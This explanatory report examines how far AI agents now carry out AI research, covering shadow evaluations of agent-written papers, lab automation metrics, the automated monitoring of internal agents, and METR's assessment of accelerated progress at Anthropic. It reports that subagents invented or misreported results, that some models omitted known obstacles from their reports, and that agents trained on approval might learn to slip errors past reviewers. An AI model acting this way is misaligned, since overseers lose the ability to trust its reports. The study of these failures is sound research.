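In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program left more of the work to the agents. Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents had to propose training methods and data to reduce a fault in a language model, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training). Benchmarks measured the fault. The model also had to keep most of its general abilities, so an agent could not succeed by making it useless.

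The agents' best methods brought significant reductions across ten faults. The reductions also held on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer test conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks matter because an agent that tries many methods may end up with one that works only on the benchmark it was using.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours designing methods for the same benchmarks. Their methods were "one-shot", meaning the researchers did not refine them after seeing results. The agents' best methods beat theirs. This comparison favours the agents, because it sets their best methods against people's first attempts. A fairer one would give both sides the same number of training runs and let both revise their work. The result does show that agents can outdo what an expert produces in a working day, which is valuable if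 a laboratory can run many agents at once.

The team also gave agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point, but this did not improve the results. This finding bears more directly on the need for human insight, since it suggests that expert ideas added nothing to what the agents could find themselves on these problems. But eight hours is a short time to come up with a new idea, and the agents may already have known similar ones from published research. People had also decided which faults mattered and built ways to measure them.

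### Whole papers under peer review

Some developers let agents choose an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers that went to blind review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Also in 2025, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

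Kirgis and colleagues consider acceptance a weak measure of research ability. NeurIPS, another leading conference, ran experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones.

Agents can also produce papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 such papers is accepted is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Sakana avoided this problem by disclosing all three of its submissions, but one success at a workshop is still little evidence of how often the system does good work.

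### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tried a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors review its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the paper's answer online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, partly from AISI, examined whether people can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other, led by a researcher at the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm for such drops that ignored harmless changes in the data and used something specific to this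 type of model.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with OpenClaw as the harness. Each had its own computer, web access, $3,000 for model calls and additional credits for GPUs. It could delegate work to subagents and check its remaining time and money at any time. It could also request reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The original deadline was five days, but the team added a sixth so the agents could improve their drafts.

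The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits scored 2 and the one on TabPFN scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the second, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap".

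The agents' engineering was much better. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of GPU hours with no human help except a fix to a fault in OpenClaw. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the crashes to a missing directory. Before the experiments, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

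The agents also started with sensible ideas. Both reviewers said the early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, and the agents made a few minor findings that interested the reviewers. For example, training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly. The agents' problems began when their first ideas ran into difficulty.

### Early commitment and unused resources

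The agent working on personality traits planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It quickly tested one, saw some encouraging results and dropped the other two after only five hours. When its main positive claim later failed, it built the paper around a negative finding. The TabPFN agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, more than 100 hours before the original deadline. It then tried to show that the alarm it had been asked to design was impossible.

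These agents rejected ideas after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. A little probability shows why that is a mistake. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being right. A small experiment would detect a real effect 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right is still:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 16%

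If an experiment large enough to detect a real effect 90% of the time found nothing, the chance that the idea works would fall to about 3%. The agents treated weak evidence as if it came from such an experiment, so they rejected ideas too quickly. Because they had started with their most ambitious ideas, each rejection left them with something less interesting.

Neither agent abandoned its approach in response to criticism, although each could have started again by giving a new subagent the original question. Over 15 rounds of revision, the reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They gave serious faults about as much weight as minor ones, and both final reports cited a favourable verdict from the most lenient outside tool.

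Both agents also stopped early. Both spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

The agents also lost track of instructions. The team had set a 48-hour minimum for exploration, which a subagent could waive if it judged the exploration sufficient. The team had also given each agent a paid credit for the best reviewing tool, but only one agent used it. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

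Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to make the results look better than they were, so dishonesty doesn't explain the failures. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The agents also dropped claims that would have attracted more attention and published the code to reproduce their results.

### Objections to the shadow evaluations

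Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed at open-ended research. The sample is small because each case takes days of an expert's time. Both papers were also ambitious empirical projects, and agents might do better on smaller questions that build directly on earlier work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that some leading members of their team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs. They published the reviews, and the logs in cases where the original paper was already public, so that others can check. Bias probably did not decide the outcome, since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults and the papers broke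 the conference's rules.

The main runs used one model in one harness. The fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN project and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working context at each restart. The project with more restarts produced the lower-scoring paper, but both agents made the same kinds of mistake. To check whether the harness was the cause, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex.

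This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. But it found a real dataset in which the data had shifted to a new pattern, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Given this repeat, a fault in OpenClaw is unlikely to explain the main result, though the repeat covers only one question and the team spent less effort adapting this harness.

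The instructions may have encouraged one of the failures, writing a paper about negative results, because the agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they'd found nothing worth publishing. The instructions can't explain why the agents gave up on their better ideas with so much time left.

Other tests of open-ended work had similar results. Kirgis and colleagues cite a July 2026 experiment by the AI Village project in which agents tried to post-train a model, and a poor choice of data was again a main cause of failure. In a paper whose title begins "Real science is harder than benchmarks", Ahmed and colleagues describe a related test in the natural sciences, run in June, in which experts compared papers by AI systems with published originals.

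Nobody outside the AI laboratories knows how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended projects and how much comes from improving well-defined scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents could greatly speed up AI development even if they can't write a good NeurIPS paper.

### Why a less explicit score makes research harder

An exact score lets an agent succeed by trial and error. Suppose 5% of its ideas are good and it can test 50. The chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and the agent can use the score to identify it.

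Now suppose there is no score, only a reviewer who approves 90% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. The share of approved ideas that are good is:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%

An agent with no feedback would pick a good idea 5% of the time. Its ideas are equally good in all three cases, so the differences in its success rate come entirely from how well something else can sort the good ideas from the bad. In human research, much of this sorting depends on the researcher's taste.

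Explicit scores also help during training. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They can produce huge numbers of coding problems with automatic checks, but they have far fewer examples of someone correctly deciding to abandon a project after two days. This fits the pattern Chen and colleagues found in self-improving systems.

But the tests differ in more than their scores:

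| Test | What people specify | Feedback during the work | Human work in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Code, goal and score | Exact score | 2 to 32 hours |
| Automated alignment researchers | Goal and benchmarks | Benchmark results | Up to 8 hours |
| Shadow evaluations | Research question | AI reviews of unknown accuracy | Months |

The agents in the shadow evaluations had to match months of work by specialists, while the automated alignment researchers had to beat at most a day's work. Some of the drop in success may come from longer projects and a higher standard. But length may not be the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment by Kirgis's group, a similar agent running on the older Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app by itself. That was also a long project, but software gives clearer signs of whether each part works.

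Even with an explicit score, agents may fail to improve. Researchers at Epoch AI had several leading models play a complex board game and keep notes on what they learned. After 30 attempts, the models had not improved. The shadow evaluations also suggest that agents have trouble using feedback, since they received useful criticism and mostly answered it with caveats.

### Whether better models or training could help

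Stronger models will probably fix some of these faults. In trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the reviewers. With extended reasoning, its work was clearly better but had the same weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol chose better data in the later run. These results from mid-2026 may not hold for long, because all of the runs came before GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success rates on real research tasks inside the company rose considerably between March and October.

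More time or money would probably help less, because the agents did not use what they had. A better harness might help, but Kirgis and colleagues had little success when they asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve their harness after the trial runs. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example and did not fix the basic problems, much the same mistake the research agents made.

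The AI reviewers rejected both weak papers even though the agents could not write good ones, which suggests that judging research may be easier for current models than doing it. If so, developers could get a better training signal by rewarding agents for work that the reviewers approve. But a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected both papers. Developers could test for this by including papers that experts consider good and checking whether the reviewers accept them.

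An agent trained to satisfy even a fairly accurate reviewer might learn to write papers with mistakes that the reviewer regularly misses. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this danger in alignment research, where many tasks have no clear criterion for success and are hard for people to supervise. Errors that people and AI reviewers both miss could leave researchers confident in a wrong answer, and adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes.

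Training on approval could also make agents less candid about their problems. The Opus agents reported their failures openly and at tedious length. Thezvi notes that OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. A researcher who hands a whole project to such an agent may have to repeat part of the work to find out what went wrong, losing some of the time the agent saved.

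## How much of the laboratories' research AI now does

Controlled tests use specially chosen problems, but some laboratories also publish figures on how much AI does in their researchers' daily work. Most of these figures use one of four measures: the share of code that AI writes, the share of tasks it completes unaided, the share of work it "leads", or the staff's estimates of uplift, meaning how much more they get done with AI.

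The four measures can give very different results for the same piece of work. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to build a new test for a language model. The agent writes 900 of the 1,000 lines of code, but it misunderstands what the test is for, and the researcher has to correct it twice. The job takes two hours, and the researcher guesses that it would have taken eight without AI. AI wrote 90% of the code and the researcher reports a fourfold uplift, but AI did not complete the task unaided and needed too much direction to count as leading. None of these results depends on whether the test was worth building.

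*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) warned that the existing data came mainly from capability benchmarks and might not reflect how much AI research the laboratories automate. Internal figures are closer to the real work, but the companies decide what to count, and outsiders can rarely check the results.

### Lines of code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging (adding to its shared codebase) as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is cautious because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and ordinary code-generating programs wrote some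 of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude.

The share of code that AI writes can be higher than the share of human work it has replaced, because the total amount of code has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and 800 in 2026, and Claude wrote 80% of the 800, the other 160 lines would still be more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. This arithmetic is rough, because the 80% covers the whole company and some of the other lines are generated automatically.

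Some of the extra code does jobs that people would have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic benefited from the fixes, but they didn't save it four years of an engineer's time, because it is unlikely to have assigned anyone to the job for that long. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

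Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2025, he put the share at well over 30%. These figures are older than Anthropic's, and the two companies may count differently, so the figures don't show which company has automated more.

A large increase in code can also lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Those figures would fit a project in which coding is about a third of the work and nothing else gets faster. Releases are a poor measure of AI research, because much of the code is for experiments that nobody will release. But a laboratory can similarly write and run far more experiments without finding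 more improvements worth putting into its next model.

### Tasks completed without help

OpenAI's measure is closer to finished work. In "The jagged frontier", its report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often agents complete research tasks on their own, grouped by how long a person would need:

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
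| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had done on the shorter ones in March.

Some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks, as OpenAI acknowledged. This effect could be large because its success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from 10% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%, even if the agents had not improved. The success rate could also understate improvement if researchers who trust their agents more give them harder tasks of the same length.

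The full range of results is wide. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for three broad phases of research between August and October, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, an article on the Russian site iXBT, adds two of the narrower tasks:

| Type of work | Success without help |
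|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (whole phase) | 69% |
| Analysis (whole phase) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (whole phase) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference | 25% |

AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, yet agents do worst at building things. These findings come from two different companies, but the measures would differ even within one company, because an agent can write nearly all the code for a task and still fail to complete it unaided, as in the example of the 900 lines. Code for inference also has to work with a large existing system and run fast on particular chips, so one mistake can ruin a task that was otherwise done well. By contrast, an agent that monitors a training run mostly has to notice when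 something goes wrong.

In its earlier report, of 6 September, OpenAI explained how it judges success. An AI classifier examined the tasks whose outcomes it could determine, and OpenAI left out the rest. This makes the results more reliable, but it probably also removes much of the work that requires judgement, such as proposing a research direction.

In the September report, OpenAI also claims to have built an automated "research intern", a goal it set in 2025. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, provided that "under human direction" includes correcting the agent along the way. In the six months before the report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour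 tasks at which agents succeeded.

Anthropic has a similar measure with much higher scores. A Claude model judges whether Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days.

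Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 35% are not directly comparable, because the companies sort tasks differently, one by how open-ended they are and the other by how long they take, and each relies on its own AI judge. Open-ended tasks can also be easy to check. In the case of the crash, the engineer could not have said in advance what was wrong, but everyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

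### Running time and spending

Both of OpenAI's reports also measure how much its researchers use agents. Here is the daily use per researcher, at the prices that OpenAI charges outside customers:

| Researcher | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Chan and colleagues propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of staff. If we assume, not unreasonably, that a researcher costs OpenAI $4,000 a day, October's median use would be worth 60% of that, and use at the 90th percentile nearly six times as much. OpenAI presumably pays less than its list prices for its own computing, so its real spending would be lower. High spending also shows only that researchers find the agents worth using, and people use more of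 a service when they don't pay for it themselves.

Running time has grown as fast. By mid-August, agents ran for 24.8 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour workdays, for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is a total across many agents and doesn't mean that they did three days of human research. An agent might spend its running time solving a problem or repeating the same mistake.

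By October, each researcher's agents were running for 5.7 workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For a researcher who works five days a week, that would be about eight workdays of agent activity for each day worked. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

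The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the agent output of the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and August. Nobody at OpenAI claims that research sped up nearly that much. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which could have let researchers run more experiments even without agents.

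OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of its main internal channels. Attendance also fell at the office hours that several teams held for people with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers who once went to a colleague were evidently getting good enough answers elsewhere. This is some of the better evidence, though less precise, because it doesn't depend on an AI judge or on anyone's estimate of time saved. But it concerns troubleshooting and doesn't show whether the experiments were good ideas.

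### The work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure of how much responsibility AI has for each kind of work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the R&D Automation Index alongside figures on the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

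- At AL3, AI collaborates. It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI leads. It can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI works fully autonomously. It would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with no human involvement.

By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. That leaves roughly two thirds at AL3, where AI collaborates under close direction.

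To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

Anthropic therefore used its own AI to rate how much of the work its AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI work is risky and that no standard method exists. The grader may be too generous or too strict. If it errs in the same way each time, the rise from February to August is more reliable than the 26% itself. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like this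 one. This would help if the evaluators rated some of the tasks themselves.

The written record may also be incomplete. A request to fix a training script leaves messages and code behind, but a researcher who decides a project isn't worth starting may leave no record. An index based on documents therefore probably captures building and testing better than the decisions that come before them.

The speed of the rise also needs careful interpretation, because the index depends on thresholds. Suppose Claude needs close direction on a hundred kinds of task, and a new model is slightly more reliable on all of them. If many were just below AL4, 25 could reach it at once, and the index would jump. The next improvement of the same size might move only five. So nobody can tell from two readings six months apart when the index will reach 50% or 100%. The step from AL4 to AL5 is also larger than the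 numbering suggests, since at AL5 AI has to find the problem for itself.

### What staff think AI is worth

Laboratories can also ask their researchers how much AI helps. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude extra jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

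METR's best-known evidence comes from a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%.

The programmers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast (1/0.8) but were actually working 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their reported fourfold uplift would actually be about 2.7-fold. But the tools, people and work were all different, so there is no particular reason to expect the same error. The trial is now useful mainly as evidence that self-reports can be wrong, and its finding that AI slowed people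 down applies to the tools of early 2025.

METR published results from a second experiment in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the original trial now needed about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. As people depend more on AI, fewer are willing to work without it for comparison. Many programmers kept tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI, and some declined to take part at all.

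OpenAI approached the question indirectly by asking what staff would give up to keep their agents for three months. According to the iXBT article, 101 members of the research organisation took part. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

The first answer implies a much smaller uplift than Anthropic's poll does. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount and agents multiply each person's output by u, a team that gives up 40% of its people but keeps the agents produces 0.6 × u times as much as the full team would without agents. The two outputs are equal when u is about 1.7. With a fourfold uplift, the team could give up 75% of its people and still match the full team's output without agents.

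This calculation is crude. People may refuse to trade away colleagues for reasons unrelated to output, and the two companies surveyed different staff about different models. But the gap may also come from the kind of work people had in mind. A researcher thinking about writing code might well say four, but losing colleagues would also mean losing their ideas and judgement, which agents don't replace as well. The staff also offered to give up less computing power than headcount, which suggests they consider computing power harder to do without.

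Infobae reports that in a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Even in so small a group, this is a striking sign of the agents' value, but the poll compared them with an assistant, who would not make most of the decisions that OpenAI reserves for people.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how fast the models themselves improve, which none of these four measures shows.

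### Who supplied the key ideas

In November, OpenAI began asking researchers where the key ideas in two of its models had come from.

OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every key idea they identified for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, though models had helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

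AI's reported contribution to the key ideas went from nothing to something between two models released about eleven weeks apart. The evidence is a handful of recollections, and people may remember their own part in a conversation better than the agent's. It is also hard to say who had an idea that failed until somebody changed it. The same is true of many human inventions, including the transformer.

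Even so, the account of GPT-6.2 Astra is more relevant to the need for human insight than any count of code or agent hours. Codex apparently did more than carry out instructions, but the researchers had chosen the problem, started the conversation and recognised that the suggestion was worth trying. OpenAI has not said how large an improvement any of these ideas produced, so Codex's contribution may have been important or minor.

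### Which parts remain human

The work of building, running and debugging experiments has changed fastest. Anthropic's success rate on open-ended problems, for example, rose from 26% to 76% in six months. People still often have to steer the agent, but they do less and less of this work by hand.

AI is also taking over the design of experiments towards a fixed goal. In April 2026, Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by the share of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

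AI seems to be improving more slowly at judging what to try next in the middle of a project. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the two choices. It rated the choice of Anthropic's best model better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the April model's choice would be better around 42% of the time overall, so researchers would still have slightly better judgement.

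OpenAI's staff are less impressed. TechRadar reports that OpenAI found weaknesses including research judgement, experiment planning and software quality, and that work which looks finished may need a lot of correction. Some researchers complained of "AI slop" that people have to check closely before scaling it up. One pre-training researcher claimed to be better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

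There is hardly any sign yet of AI taking over the choice of research priorities. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output in August by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. But volume is a poor measure of influence. Agents could greatly influence research by writing a sentence of advice before every major decision, and that advice would still be a tiny fraction of their output because the code for a single project can run to thousands of lines. OpenAI also says that people set its priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, though it might reserve some of these decisions for people even if AI could make them.

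Anthropic argues that automating the rest would be enough to speed up research greatly. In its view, breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The history of efficiency gains only partly supports this argument, because much of the measured gain came from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. AI could now speed up much of the routine engineering behind such gains, but it would still be working on ideas that people had found.

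Meanwhile, people have more work to check. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company now has a Claude model review every proposed change, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The monitoring of agents is even more automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity a week for further automated review, and Mint reports that about 50 a week reached a person.

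## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

A laboratory can hand much of its research work to AI agents without its models improving any faster. It might learn little from the extra experiments, or the agents' help might only make up for good ideas becoming harder to find. Showing that AI is speeding up AI progress requires evidence that capabilities now improve faster than before, and that AI's work caused the change. The cause is harder to establish, because AI companies have also bought more chips, hired more people and changed how they train models, all of which could contribute to a faster pace.

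METR attempted both steps in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had much better data than earlier outside studies, but Anthropic allowed it to publish only part of that data.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to the blogger thezvi, who quotes the report at length. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

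METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). thezvi points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that its researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

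METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

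### The break in October 2025

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese press account, Anthropic's best score rose by about 15 points a year until 7 October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards.

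METR estimates the increase in pace at 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The effect is larger for a quantity that grows exponentially. One that tripled every year at the old pace would triple every six months at twice the pace, and so grow ninefold in a year.

Most of the METR staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which reflects how closely the scores fit the two lines. The wider range presumably also allows for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

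Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had suggested a milder explanation, that new tools and new ways of evaluating models caused a one-off jump, after which progress would return to its old pace. METR compared this with a lasting speed-up by fitting both explanations to the models up to Mythos 5, then predicting the scores of four later models. 新智元 reports that the lasting speed-up made better predictions in 81% of statistical resamples. Its typical error was 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 for the one-off jump.

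This is fairly good evidence, but it covers a short period. The four later models all appeared within a few months, and over four months, growth of 29 points a year adds less than five points more than growth of 15 points a year. Faults in the benchmarks can change a score by a good part of that difference. METR found that three of the 15 benchmarks used for the newest model, which it calls Model 4, had broken or extremely hard questions at the top end. Leaving out those three raised the model's score from 178.6 to 179.7.

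Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in September or October, scored above 50% on all 15 benchmarks, so the index places it above the difficulty level of every test. Its index score therefore depends on the hardest questions in each test, including the faulty ones. This is more likely to hide progress than to exaggerate it.

Other weaknesses could make the speed-up look larger than it is. The AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that a program can check, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less certain about broader ones. Anthropic's models may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If their normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, 29 points would be only a 1.6-fold increase.

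METR also gives reasons why it may have underestimated the change. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has at times understated how quickly models' real-world effects were growing. All of this concerns only Anthropic.

### The case that AI caused it

METR had thought a large speed-up unlikely because research yields diminishing returns and progress had depended on growing amounts of compute. A company would probably need to increase some other input very quickly to double the pace of progress. METR looked at training compute, data and algorithmic progress to find out which had changed.

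METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and this is one of its firmest findings. According to 新智元, Anthropic's training compute grew more slowly after October 2025 than before. This makes the other explanations, better algorithms and better data, more likely. People can produce both with or without help from AI.

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. A larger research staff and more computing power for running models account for most of the rest. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses that METR considers the 80% very uncertain. The estimate applies to October 2026, not the whole year, because METR thinks AI's contribution has grown and other causes played a large role in late 2025.

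Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind the 80%, and much of what they can read is testimony from Anthropic's researchers. METR interviewed 11 of them in late September, and 新智元 describes several of the conversations. One researcher said that the time from an idea to a running experiment had fallen by 80%, and that only ideas and computing power now limited the work. Another estimated a threefold speed-up overall and compared it to suddenly having several postdocs and graduate students.

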